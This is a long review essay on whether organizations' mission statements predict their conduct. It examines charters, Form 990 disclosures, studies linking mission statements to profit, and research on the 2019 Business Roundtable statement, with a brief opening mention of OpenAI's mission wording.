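# Do mission statements predict what organizations do? The evidence from management research and its use in judging AI developers

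## What mission statements are and what it means for one to predict conduct

A mission statement is a short public text in which an organization states what it exists to do and, often, for whom. Grimes, Williams and Zhao quote Citigroup's in *Anchors Aweigh*: "We responsibly provide financial services that enable growth and economic progress." Organizations also rewrite these texts, and observers sometimes treat an edit as a sign of what the organization will do next. Ebrahim did so in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* after the AI developer OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission sentence in its tax filing for 2024.

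Whether that kind of inference is sound depends on how well wording predicts conduct. Conduct here means what an organization observably does, including the activities it runs, how it spends its money, which clients it serves, and which rules it keeps or breaks. Profit and reputation are outcomes of conduct, so a researcher can link mission statements to profit without learning what the firms did.

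There is less research on this point than the popularity of mission statements would suggest. In *The real mission of the mission statement*, Alegre, Berbegal-Mirabent and colleagues (2018) reviewed 53 articles and sorted them under four themes: how organizations develop their statements, what components the statements have, how they affect employees and how they affect performance. No theme is devoted to revisions or later conduct. They concluded that mission statements are "widely used in practice but poorly researched in theory."

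### Mission statements, charters, values and policies

Organizations publish several kinds of text about themselves. In *Purpose in the For-Profit Firm*, George, Haas and colleagues (2021) distinguish the mission statement from the vision, which describes the future the firm is working toward, and from values, the beliefs and principles meant to guide its actions. For predicting conduct, it is more practical to sort these texts by who can change them and who can enforce them.

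| Text | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The board or senior management | Ordinarily nobody outside |
| Purpose clause in a charter | Board and shareholders together; in a corporation without stock, the governing body | Some shareholders of a public benefit corporation; the state attorney general for a charity |
| Values list | The board or senior management | Ordinarily nobody outside |
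| Operating policy | The board or the managers who issued it | Managers, over their own staff |

A charter is the founding document that a corporation files with a state. Most ordinary companies adopt a purpose clause that permits any lawful business, so a reader learns nothing from it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation, which is a type of for-profit company, must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. To amend a charter, the board must act first and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must agree, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. Enforcement is limited, because only shareholders who together own at least 2% of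 the stock (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over the balancing duty, and the directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty on account of the named benefit.

Charities have no shareholders, and in Delaware a majority of the governing body can amend the charter of a corporation without stock, according to Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024). But an amendment may not change how a charity can use money it has already received. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp* (1985), New York's highest court held that a charitable corporation could not amend its charter against the purposes for which it had received its funds without something like cy pres, the procedure by which a court redirects a gift to a purpose close to the original one. In California, an amendment does not by itself lift the limits that a trust places on a charity's property, according to FindLaw's *California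 Code, Corporations Code*. State attorneys general enforce these limits because charitable trusts serve broad purposes and usually have no identifiable beneficiaries who could go to court, as The ALI Adviser explains. Most attorneys general can pursue directors who breach their duties and can dissolve the organization, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101*.

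So a board can rewrite the mission sentence on its website in an afternoon and leave every legally binding purpose exactly where it was.

Values lists carry even less weight in court. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had publicly praised the company's standards and then broken its ethics code, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The D&O Diary (2017), a blog on directors' liability, reports that the judges considered a code of conduct "inherently aspirational," so statements about it could not be objectively verified. The case concerned securities fraud, and a company can still discipline its staff under its own code. But a bare list of values is vaguer than an ethics code, so a plaintiff would presumably fare no better with one.

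An operating policy, such as a hospital's rules on who receives free care, is most closely tied to conduct. Staff have to apply it, and an outsider with a copy can often check whether they did.

### Three questions about wording and conduct

Suppose a charity's mission is to teach the adults of its city to read. The statement matches present conduct if the charity spends this year's money on reading classes for adults. It predicts later conduct to the extent that an observer who knew only what the charity wrote in 2020 could guess its program in 2025. If the board changes "adults" to "families" in 2023, the revision predicts a change in conduct when classes for children appear afterward.

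Studies often merge these questions, but the answers can differ. A sentence may match an organization's work perfectly in 2020 because the board wrote it to describe what was already under way, and then fail as a forecast because the work changed. A sentence may also forecast well simply because most organizations change slowly. Last year's accounts would have forecast this year's program too, so the wording adds predictive value only if it improves on a forecast made from those accounts. The revision question needs a comparison group, since many organizations start or drop programs in any given year without changing their mission statements.

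The large banks in the 2008 financial crisis show how easily we can confuse whether conduct matches a mission statement with whether the statement predicts conduct. Grimes (2019) points out that their mission statements emphasized integrity, competence and trusting relationships with customers, yet high-risk behavior followed. This is good evidence of a mismatch, but almost no evidence about prediction until we know what the more cautious banks had written. If they had used the same words, the wording didn't predict either high or low risk.

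None of these questions requires the wording to cause anything, because a mission statement can predict conduct without influencing it. For example, a board that has already voted to open a clinic may edit its mission statement in March and open the clinic in September. Anyone who noticed the edit could have forecast the clinic, but the clinic would have opened without it. A new chief executive or funder can likewise bring about both the edit and the change in conduct. Causation matters to a board wondering whether a better statement would improve its organization, but an outsider deciding what to expect needs only a reliable association. An association that rests on a common cause can, however, vanish when circumstances change.

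### Four accounts of what a statement does

In the simplest account, people use the statement as a guide. Grimes and colleagues describe a mission as a bridge between an organization's identity and its actions that focuses members' attention so that they act in line with what they take the organization to be. On this view, the wording changes first and conduct follows as managers move budgets and staff, which may take a long time. George and colleagues treat framing and formalizing a purpose as separate from realizing it, so that researchers do not mistake the presence of a purpose for its results. Tafuro and Piccaluga (2025), who reviewed 118 articles on corporate purpose, found that firms still struggle to put it into practice, partly because the idea is abstract.

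A second possibility is that the statement records decisions already taken. The organization makes a decision, its conduct usually starts to change, and the wording changes afterwards. Grimes and colleagues offer Facebook as an example of wording that followed conduct. The company long described its mission as making the world more open and connected, and in 2017 it adopted a new sentence about building community. They read this as a response to criticism of its handling of users' data and its role in US elections. The example fits less well than they suggest, since an investigation they cite as part of that criticism dates from 2018. The record account can also be hard to distinguish from the guide account. If the board decides privately, then edits the text, then launches the program, an outsider sees the wording change before the conduct, as the guide account predicts. Only the date of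 the decision could separate the two, and it seldom appears in published texts.

Leaders may also write mission statements to attract funders, customers or recruits. Ebrahim notes that because US charities' tax returns are public, they have become a way for nonprofits to signal their missions. Firms have similar reasons to signal. George and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 89% of US consumers thought well of companies that put purpose first. If signaling is the main motive, the wording should change when the audience or its tastes change, for instance before a round of fundraising. Conduct would then follow the statement only where the audience can check it or where the money comes with conditions.

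Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take nothing to send and bind nobody. Cheap talk can still inform when the sender and the audience want the same thing. A charity looking for volunteers who enjoy teaching gains nothing by posing as a sports club, so its description of itself is probably accurate. But if a donor wants clinics and the charity mainly wants the donation, the charity has a reason to write "clinics" whatever it plans, and a sensible donor discounts the word. Mission statements may not be pure cheap talk, because outsiders use published claims as standards for judging later actions, as Grimes and colleagues stress. An organization that visibly betrays its mission statement can therefore damage its reputation, though a vague statement reduces that risk.

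In the most skeptical account, a mission statement protects an organization's legitimacy without guiding its work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and many other organizations adopt the offices, programs and goals that society expects because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. The expected forms often conflict with efficient practice and with one another. Organizations cope by decoupling, which means adopting a formal statement or policy while daily practice continues unaffected. Managers hand the work to professionals, keep inspection to a minimum and leave goals "ambiguous or vacuous." In Meyer and Rowan's example, a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, and it can always show that it has treated them.

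The shield account predicts that wording changes when outside expectations change, while conduct stays the same or changes for unrelated practical reasons. It also predicts that organizations in one field will have similar statements and dissimilar practices. Decoupling should be strongest where outsiders find output hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan put schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units at that end of the scale and makers of easily inspected products at the other. They did not consider decoupling fraud, since the staff often work hard and in good faith. Their article argues about formal structure in general and supports the argument with illustrations, so how far it holds for mission statements needs to be tested.

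One organization can fit more than one of these descriptions, which makes single cases hard to interpret. If an organization edits its mission statement and its conduct doesn't change afterward, the edit might be a shield, an empty signal, or an honest record of a change that happened two years earlier.

### Two senses of mission drift

Mission drift is the movement of an organization's conduct away from its purpose. The term comes largely from research on hybrids, which *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes as organizations that pursue a social mission through market mechanisms. That research usually measures drift from the original purpose, so a lender founded to serve the poor drifts when it turns to larger loans for wealthier clients. Other writers measure drift from the current mission statement. Grimes and colleagues, for example, recall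 that the airline JetBlue described its mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel" when the public saw it as mistreating its passengers.

After a mission statement is edited, measuring drift against the original purpose and against the current one can give opposite results. Suppose the literacy charity switches from teaching adults to teaching families and rewrites its statement to match. It has drifted from its original purpose but not from its current one. If it rewrites the statement but goes on teaching only adults, it has drifted from its current purpose but not from its original one. A researcher who measures drift only against the current statement will therefore record drift as corrected whenever a board rewords the statement to match what the organization already does.

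Grimes and colleagues define drift as a discontinuity that audiences perceive, so whether it has occurred depends partly on the audience. In a published reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) objected that the theory assumes a single clear mission, while almost all organizations have several objectives. When a nanotechnology start-up puts more money into basic science, one observer sees drift away from selling products and another sees an investment in future products. They also objected that the theory blurs the line between drift and deliberate strategic change, whereas earlier work had reserved the word for a slow, unintended process that people often recognize only in retrospect. Both objections seem right, and they give anyone who alleges drift a reason to name the purpose and the conduct being compared.

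### Form 990 and the odds ratio

Much of what outsiders can learn about American charities comes from Form 990, the public annual return that most larger tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS, the US tax agency. On the first page, the organization describes either its mission or its most significant activities for the year, whichever it wishes to highlight. In Part III, it must give the mission as its governing body adopted it, or enter "None." Part III is better evidence of what the board has endorsed, because the wording on the first page may change simply because the organization chose to highlight activities that year.

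Part III also covers conduct. The organization must disclose any significant new program and any significant change in how it runs its programs. It must also describe its three largest programs by expense, with measures such as the number of clients served, and ordinary charities must report dollar figures for each. A researcher can therefore compare the wording of a mission statement with the organization's conduct each year using a single document. However, organizations file after the year has ended, so two successive returns rarely show in which month a board changed its mission statement, or whether a new program was already running by then.

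An officer must sign the return, and the IRS can fine an organization for incorrect information. Those fines encourage a charity to copy its mission accurately but don't particularly encourage it to live up to that mission. The IRS requires organizations applying for tax exemption to describe the activities that carry out their mission, and does not accept a mission statement alone.

Studies that link wording to a yes-or-no event, such as opening a new program, often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. Suppose 20 of 100 charities that revise their missions then open a new program, compared with 10 of 100 similar charities that do not revise theirs. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the charities that revised and 10 to 90, or about 0.11, for those that did not. Dividing the first by the second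 gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where a ratio of 1 would mean no association.

The probability in this example only doubles, from 10% to 20%, though the odds ratio of 2.25 is easy to misread as "2.25 times as likely." If the figures were 60 and 40 charities out of 100, the odds ratio would still be 2.25, but the probability would be only 1.5 times as high. The ratio also doesn't show how often a forecast would be correct. With the original figures, an observer who predicted a new program at each of the 100 charities that revised their missions would have been wrong 80 times.

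## Business firms: mission statements and financial performance

Researchers studying the effects of mission statements have most often examined whether firms that have them, or have better ones, earn more. Management writers give two main reasons to expect this: a shared purpose should motivate staff, and it should help managers decide how to allocate money and time. In both cases, the statement would raise earnings by changing how the firm behaves. Most researchers have compared statements directly with financial results, without measuring those changes in behavior.

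Early results conflict, as *Company Mission Statements and Financial Performance* (Atrill, Omran and Pointon, 2005) recounts. Rarick and Vitton reported in 1995 that firms with mission statements had a higher return on equity (profit relative to the owners' investment), but two 1991 studies, one by Klemm and colleagues and one by Coats and colleagues, had found no difference in profits. Pearce and David found that large US firms with higher profit margins had more comprehensive statements, but O'Gorman and Doran found no link between comprehensiveness and sales growth at smaller Irish firms.

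### The survey of 136 Canadian firms

For their preliminary working paper *Does Mission Matter?*, Bart and Baetz (1995) sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of Canada's 500 top-listed industrial corporations and received 136 usable replies (27.2%). They compared groups of firms on eight measures. Six came from published accounts and covered sales, profits, return on sales, return on assets, and the yearly change in sales and in profits. The executives reported the other two, which were the share of sales from new products and how much the mission statement influenced individual behavior.

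Firms with a mission statement did no better than firms without one on any of the eight. Bart and Baetz found differences only when they asked how managers felt about the statement and what managers did with it. For the last comparison in the table below, executives rated how much their firm took the mission into account in ten internal arrangements, including budgets, job descriptions, rewards, recruitment and training. Bart and Baetz added up the ratings and called the total "mission-organization alignment."

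| Comparison | Measures on which the first group did better, out of eight | Measures left under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Has a mission statement, or has none | 0 | 0 |
| Managers satisfied with the statement, or dissatisfied | 2 | 1 |
| Managers satisfied with how the firm wrote it, or dissatisfied | 5 | 2 |
| High alignment, or low | 6 | 2 |

The middle column uses Bart and Baetz's own threshold, which accepts a difference in the expected direction if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 10% of the time. The right-hand column uses the more common 5% threshold and allows for differences in either direction, which doubles each of their reported probabilities. Differences in executives' own ratings of the statement's influence pass this stricter test in all of the last three rows. Only two differences in financial results also pass. Firms whose managers liked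 the drafting process had higher sales, which may mean only that they were bigger companies, and firms with high alignment had better profit growth.

The finding of no difference in the first row is also weak evidence. Profits in the sample ranged from a loss of about C$1 billion to a gain of C$329 million, and a modest benefit would be hard to detect amid that much variation. If half the firms had lacked a mission statement, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. A smaller difference or an uneven split would have lowered that chance.

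Bart and Baetz also examined what the statements contained. They concluded that effective statements are short, name few stakeholders and objectives, and leave the firm's business and customers undefined. The evidence for this is weak. They compared seven features of the statements on eight measures, and nine of the 56 comparisons were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce five or six. For two of the nine, the paper's text states the opposite of what its table shows. It reports higher profits at firms that left their business undefined, and more influence on employees from statements that left customers undefined.

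The published version of the study, *The Relationship Between Mission Statements and Firm Performance* (Bart and Baetz, 1998), reached a milder conclusion from the same number of firms. It describes mission statements and some of their characteristics as "selectively associated" with higher performance. That is a fair description, but making many comparisons on a modest sample also tends to produce selective associations by chance.

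Atrill and colleagues sorted 143 UK-listed companies by whether their mission statements put shareholders first, balanced the interests of several groups, focused on customers or aimed at market leadership. They then compared returns, allowing for each company's size, debt, tax and exposure to swings in the stock market. Among service companies, a focus on shareholders was associated with different three-year stock returns, but a simpler model using only company size explained those returns about as well. Among the other companies, a focus on shareholders was not associated with different stock returns, while companies aiming at market leadership did worse. A focus on customers was not associated with different returns in either group.

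### Alignment and employee behavior

If having a mission statement makes no visible difference but using one does, the explanation should lie inside the firm. In *A model of the impact of mission statements on firm performance*, Bart, Bontis and Taggar (2001) tested such an explanation on 83 large Canadian and US organizations. They found that the mission had more influence on what employees did where commitment to it was stronger and where internal structure, policies and procedures were more closely aligned with it. This influence on employees had the most direct relationship with financial performance.

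An earlier draft, *A Model of the Impact of Mission Rationale, Content, Process and Alignment* (Bart and Taggar, 1998), sets out the supposed sequence in more detail. In this model, managers' reasons for writing a mission statement, such as motivating staff or guiding the use of resources, shape what it specifies about goals and methods. Clear content makes people more satisfied with the mission and makes it easier to align policies with it. Satisfaction increases commitment, and commitment and alignment change how employees behave, which in turn affects financial results.

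The sequence is plausible, and it agrees with the distinction between mission statements and operating policies. A mission statement on the wall doesn't tell a sales clerk what to do differently, but a bonus rule based on it does. However, neither version of the study observed employees' behavior directly. In the draft, 43% of respondents were chairs, chief executives, presidents or general managers and another 30% were vice presidents, so "employee behavior" largely measured senior managers' beliefs about how their employees behaved.

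The model also changed between versions. The draft, whose abstract reports a sample of 71 organizations, linked behavior directly to satisfaction with the mission's content and to alignment. The published version replaced satisfaction with commitment. Researchers often revise a model as data come in, but they need a fresh sample to confirm a model revised on similar data.

The method also cannot establish which way cause and effect run. Bart and Taggar called their model causal, meaning that they assumed a direction for each link and estimated its strength. Because the answers were collected at one time, a model in which good profits make executives feel committed could fit just as well.

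The most direct attempt to connect wording with conduct in this group of studies is Bart's 1996 survey of 75 organizations, which Bart and Taggar summarize. Innovative firms were more likely to practice certain standards of behavior when their mission statements included them. Firms that practiced these standards tended to get a larger share of their sales from new products, though the written standards had no direct link to performance. This is the pattern one would expect if wording affects performance by changing conduct. However, the evidence again came from senior managers, and a manager who has just been asked about a written standard has some reason to report that the firm meets it.

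Braun, Wesche and colleagues (2012) reached a compatible conclusion in *Effectiveness of mission statements in organizations*, a wider review that also covered nonprofits and results other than profit. They concluded that effectiveness depends on why an organization develops its mission statement, how it develops and introduces the statement, what the statement contains, and what individuals think of it. This makes effectiveness hard for an outsider to judge from the published statement, which shows only the content.

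### The meta-analysis and the Rice summary

In 2011, Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer tried to settle the disagreement over profits with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies. Across 14 studies, they found a small positive relation between mission statements and financial performance. Statisticians usually call a correlation of about 0.1 "small", and a correlation of that size would account for about 1% of the differences in performance among firms.

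They also found that the size of the relation depended on how researchers had measured both the mission and performance. In the Canadian survey, for example, the same 136 firms gave no positive results when researchers tested whether a mission statement existed, but six when they tested whether managers used it. An average that mixes such measures doesn't show the effect of either having a mission statement or following one.

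Rice Business' *Mission statements do nothing for corporate financial performance, research shows* gives a much starker account. The article, which promotes a book co-written by Vikas Mittal, a marketing professor at the school, cites a meta-analysis of "1,945 companies and managers" in which the correlation was "statistically zero." This may well be the 2011 meta-analysis, but the article gives neither authors nor a title, so the match is unconfirmed. If it is the same study, the article misstates the overall result, since Desmidt and colleagues found a small positive relation. If it is a different study, the two meta-analyses disagree and the article mentions only the less favorable one.

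The total of 1,945 also calls for some caution because it mixes companies with managers. Pooling studies that contradict one another leaves a wider margin of error than a single sample of that size would have. In such a sample, a correlation of zero would have a margin of only about 0.04 either way, which would rule out all but tiny effects.

On a narrower point, Rice Business correctly reports that having a mission statement was unrelated to return on assets among the 136 large Canadian companies Bart and Baetz studied. It leaves out their finding that high alignment was associated with a better return on assets, although that result narrowly fails the stricter test.

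Mittal argues that mission statements have no effect because they reinforce what executives already believe and distract them from customers. As evidence, the book compares the statements of 50 US energy-industry suppliers with customers' priorities. Only 5% of the statements mentioned service and support, which customers weighted at 24%, while 33% emphasized product and service quality, which customers weighted at 15%. These percentages are on different scales, since the first in each pair is a share of statements and the second is a share of total importance to customers. A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't measure how the firms served their customers, since a supplier can answer calls promptly without mentioning it in its mission statement.

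### Weaknesses the studies share

The faults of the Canadian surveys are common in the field. Desmidt and Heene (2006), in *Methodology in mission statement research*, examined 63 empirical articles published between 1987 and 2005 and found that 68% relied on questionnaires. Most of the surveys had one respondent per organization, nearly always a top executive. Desmidt and Heene cite an earlier methodologist who called it "naïve and unlikely to be justified" to assume that such a person can report on the whole organization without bias. The problem gets worse when the same executive rates both the mission and its effects. An executive who feels positive about the company will tend to rate both highly, so the ratings will correlate even if the mission has no effect.

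The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. An executive who is proud of the firm's mission has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Desmidt and Heene identified 26 cases in which researchers should have checked for this kind of bias, but the researchers addressed it in only six.

Timing is a more basic problem. If mission statements improve results, they presumably take a while to do so, but only one of the 63 articles followed organizations over time, and it studied public schools. The rest looked at organizations at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the mission raised profits or higher profits gave managers time to work on the mission.

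A firm's performance may affect what its mission statement says. Atrill and colleagues note that in the 1998 study, firms with financial goals in their mission statements performed worse. Bart and Baetz suggested that struggling firms may add such goals because their managers are worried about money. Bart had raised the same doubt in a 1997 study of 44 industrial firms, where it was unclear whether including a component improved performance or performance affected which components firms included.

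Selective publication could bias the whole literature toward positive findings, because journals and authors tend to prefer them to null results. Several studies that found no effect were published, so the selection was not complete. Still, even mild selection could produce a small positive average where no effect exists, and a meta-analysis of published work inherits any bias in the studies it includes.

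### What a null result on profit implies about conduct

If better studies showed conclusively that mission statements have no relation to profit, that would count against the claim that they generally improve management enough to affect profit. It would be very little evidence about whether firms follow their mission statements.

Two retailers could both follow their missions fully and have opposite financial results. One whose mission is to offer the lowest prices in town might gain customers and see its profit rise by $2 million, while one whose mission is to pay its staff well might have higher costs and see its profit fall by $2 million. Their average change in profit would be zero, the same as if both had ignored their missions. In this research, a firm that follows an expensive mission may even look like a failure.

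A positive result would be nearly as hard to interpret. Profitable firms might write better mission statements because they can afford consultants, and the statements might have no effect on what the firms do. Comparing firms with and without a mission statement also ignores what the statements say, since it puts a bank that promises prudence in the same group as one that promises growth.

Research that checked conduct directly would avoid these problems, but the field has done little of it. Alegre and colleagues had no theme for it in their review, and they found that most of the articles start from a practical management concern and lack a deep theoretical foundation. The lack of theory may help explain the gap, because researchers with no theory of how a mission statement affects budgets have little reason to examine them. Studies of how firms treat their workers and communities come closer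 to testing whether companies act on what they publish.

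## Business firms: the 2019 Business Roundtable statement and the treatment of stakeholders

On August 19, 2019, the Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation. Since 1997 the association had maintained in its governance principles that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. The 181 chief executives who signed the new statement committed to delivering value to all their stakeholders, namely customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders.

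All the signatories endorsed the same statement on the same date, and most US companies did not sign it. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups before and after that date, which is a better design than the one-time surveys behind most of the profit studies. It is still not an experiment, because companies chose whether to sign.

How much the wording changed is debatable. The Roundtable's press release announced a move away from "shareholder primacy", the principle that managers should ultimately run a company for its shareholders. But in a newspaper advertisement, the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), the signatories said the old language did not accurately describe how they already worked. They were therefore presenting the edit partly as a record of existing conduct. They added that boards must remain firmly committed to their duties to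 shareholders. The old language was also less stark than the press release implied. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Business Roundtable Broadens Scope of a Corporation’s Purpose to Include Other Stakeholders* (2019) notes that the 2012 version already mentioned obligations to employees, communities and government.

The signatories' commitments were also vague. They promised to pay employees "fairly" and to embrace "sustainable practices," without giving amounts, dates or an order of priority. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita describe a company that already pays enough to attract and keep good staff. If it cuts dividends to raise wages further, employees gain and shareholders lose. The Roundtable held that all these interests are inseparable in the long term, which gives a manager no guidance on that choice. Almost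 any wage policy is compatible with the Statement, so researchers had to choose their own standards, and much of their disagreement comes from that choice.

### Violations and emissions

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, looked at penalties for breaking the law. They used Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First records penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. Most of the labor cases concern workplace safety or unpaid wages.

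Of the original signatories, 141 were listed US companies with enough financial data to study. Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared them with 3,961 other listed companies, giving more weight to those that most resembled the signatories so the two groups matched on market value, profitability, debt, foreign sales and several other features. Their main test covers 2018, the last full year before the Statement, and 2020, the first full year after it.

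| Type of violation | Gap between signatories and peers, in percentage points | Signatories with a violation in a given year (approximate) | Peers with a violation in a given year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 21.2 | 65% | 44% |
| Labor | 14.3 | 45% | 31% |
| Environmental | 10.8 | 25% | 14% |

The gaps are Raghunandan and Rajgopal's estimates. The last two columns show rates placed equally far above and below the overall rate in their sample, with each gap as the difference between them, so they are only a guide to scale. For labor violations, the two rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.8.

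Signatories' own operations and the energy they bought also produced more carbon emissions per dollar of revenue, and signatories received government subsidies more often. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant difference between signatories and other firms in major settlements of wage or discrimination lawsuits, chief executives' pay or board independence.

The higher violation rates may partly reflect the type of business the signatories run. Safety inspectors have more to find at a company with 300 warehouses than at one of equal market value with three offices, and matching companies on financial features may not remove that difference. The results held when Raghunandan and Rajgopal measured size by number of employees, so the type of business probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

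For prediction, the change over time matters more than the gap. If signing predicted better treatment of stakeholders, violations at signatories should have fallen relative to those at their peers. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant relative fall in labor, environmental or overall violations. The result was the same when they compared 2017–2018 with 2020–2021. They found some evidence that signatories cut their total emissions, but not their emissions per dollar of revenue, and they suspect that the companies simply produced less.

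A null result from 141 companies, in years disrupted by the pandemic, doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also caution that signatories might improve later. But a large, prompt change in conduct would probably have shown up.

### Board approval and governance documents

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argued in *'Stakeholder' Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* that a chief executive who intends to change a company's purpose would normally take the matter to the board. They cited their survey, reported in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, which asked companies that signed the Statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the board had not approved it and one said it had.

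The replies cover little more than a quarter of the signatories. However, a company whose board had voted for the Statement had good reason to say so, so it is unlikely that many of the companies that didn't reply had held such a vote. The finding is consistent with executives signing for publicity or because they sincerely believed they already met the standard, and in either case they were not planning to change what their companies did.

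Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed more than 600 documents from 128 listed US companies that signed the Statement. They focused on corporate governance guidelines, which boards typically approve and often update, and which usually describe whose interests directors should serve. In the two years after the Statement, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines. Only nine of them changed the language on corporate purpose, while 57 kept language that committed directors only to shareholders. Apple updated its guidelines on the Statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

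Other documents followed the same pattern. Only one company's bylaws mentioned stakeholders in a relevant way. Most companies left the Statement out of their 2020 proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before voting at the annual meeting. All the companies continued to pay directors in ways that tied their interests to the share price, and none based directors' pay on a measure of how stakeholders fared.

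This evidence compares the statement with other documents rather than with what the companies did. A retailer can raise its starting wage without changing its governance guidelines. Boards also had a legal reason to leave the guidelines alone. About 70% of the listed signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where courts hold that directors must ultimately serve shareholders, so a board that formally ranked employees as shareholders' equals could invite a lawsuit. The unchanged documents are good evidence that the companies did not adopt a new purpose, but weaker evidence about how they treated their stakeholders.

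### Defenders and a study with better results

The Business Roundtable's *One Year Later* described the Statement both as a better reflection of what chief executives already did and as a challenge to do more. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, wrote at the time that "companies have held to their commitments." Examples of good conduct by signatories can't establish that, because companies that never signed also raised wages and gave to charity during the pandemic.

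The economist Colin Mayer defended the broader idea of governing companies for all stakeholders. He argued that business leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers, so the difficulty of balancing interests is no reason to reject the approach. Bebchuk and Tallarita replied that they had instead raised the difficulty to show that everything would depend on the leaders' discretion. Their reply matters for forecasting because, if a statement leaves every hard choice to the leader who signed it, reading it adds little to what a forecaster could predict from knowing the leader.

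Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that signing is nonetheless more informative than talk that carries no risk, because an executive who signs and then mistreats employees risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Executives who never meant to honor the Statement face more of this risk, so they have more reason not to sign. On this view, the Statement can help investors identify companies that will treat stakeholders well, even if it creates no enforceable duty and leaves shareholder primacy intact.

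Dammann and Lawrence compared signatories of the statement with other listed US companies of similar size and finances, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from the data company Refinitiv. In 2019, signatories scored higher on human rights, treatment of the workforce, communities, emissions, environmental innovation and use of resources. The difference on product responsibility was not significant. Signatories still scored higher in 2021.

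Those results show that signatories had higher scores, but it is harder to say whether signing predicted improvement. Dammann and Lawrence report that signatories' workforce and community scores rose by larger percentages between 2019 and 2021 than those of other companies with the same starting score. They found no such effect in the other categories and warn that the workforce result is not particularly robust. Their estimates also show the simple gap between the groups narrowing slightly, from 12.5 to 11 points out of 100 for workforce and from 6.7 to 5.6 for community.

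Both patterns can appear in the same data without any change in conduct. Suppose a signatory that usually scores 65 and a non-signatory that usually scores 50 happen to score 60 in 2019. By 2021 each will probably have moved back toward its usual score, so the signatory will seem to have improved and the non-signatory to have declined. Matching companies on a single year's score tends to create this false impression whenever one group has a higher average. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, who did not match on the starting score, found that the signatories' lead in Refinitiv's ratings shrank after 2019.

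A second test concerned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia. Dammann and Lawrence treat this as a sign of respect for human dignity. They controlled for size, debt, profitability and industry, but their list of controls does not include whether a company had any business in Russia. Large multinationals were more likely both to sign and to operate there, so the difference may be weak evidence about signatories' values.

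The ratings and the penalties give opposite results partly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite evidence that ESG scores correlate with how much information companies voluntarily disclose, but not with their legal violations or emissions. A company can publish a detailed safety policy, earn a good score and still have unsafe warehouses. Dammann and Lawrence answer that investors should decide which ratings matter to them, and that even critics of ESG ratings have praised Refinitiv's for relying on objective measures. That answer is reasonable if the aim is to forecast ratings. Penalties are the better measure for forecasting how a company treats its workers, although they capture only the conduct that inspectors detect.

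The costly-signal argument also implies that executives of the original signatories should be more sincere than those of companies that signed later. The original signatories took a larger risk because they could not know how the public would react, while later signatories had already seen that little happened. Raghunandan and Rajgopal instead found that the original signatories had worse records than their peers, while 40 later signatories did not differ from theirs. The comparison is weak because there were so few late signatories, but it does not support the argument.

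### Three studies of company wording

The Roundtable's joint statement expressly left each company with its own corporate purpose. In *Do Firms Practice What They Preach?*, Bartkus and Glassman (2008) compared the stakeholders named in companies' own mission statements with ratings of how the companies treated them. Companies that mentioned employees, customers or communities treated those groups no better than companies that left them out. However, companies that mentioned a particular social issue, such as the environment or diversity, tended to act differently on that issue.

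Bartkus and Glassman suggest that companies name the usual stakeholder groups because everyone expects them to, whereas naming an issue reflects a policy decision. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations that adopt the language society expects. It also makes statistical sense if nearly every company mentions its customers and fewer mention diversity unprompted, because a statement nearly every company makes can't do much to distinguish between them. The study shows a match between wording and conduct at about the same time, so it doesn't show whether the wording would have predicted conduct several years later.

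*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) examined the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, advertised on their websites. About 70% advertised integrity or respect. The advertised values had no association with company performance, in line with the null findings on mission statements and profit. The study also used surveys in which employees judged whether managers were honest and whether their actions matched their words. Companies whose managers were rated higher on these measures tended to perform better.

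An outsider who wants to know whether a company's managers are honest would therefore learn more from asking the staff than from reading the website. Employees of a successful company may think more kindly of its managers, which would bias the surveys. But that bias can't explain why the advertised values were so uninformative. When more than two-thirds of companies claim a virtue, the claim does little to distinguish between them.

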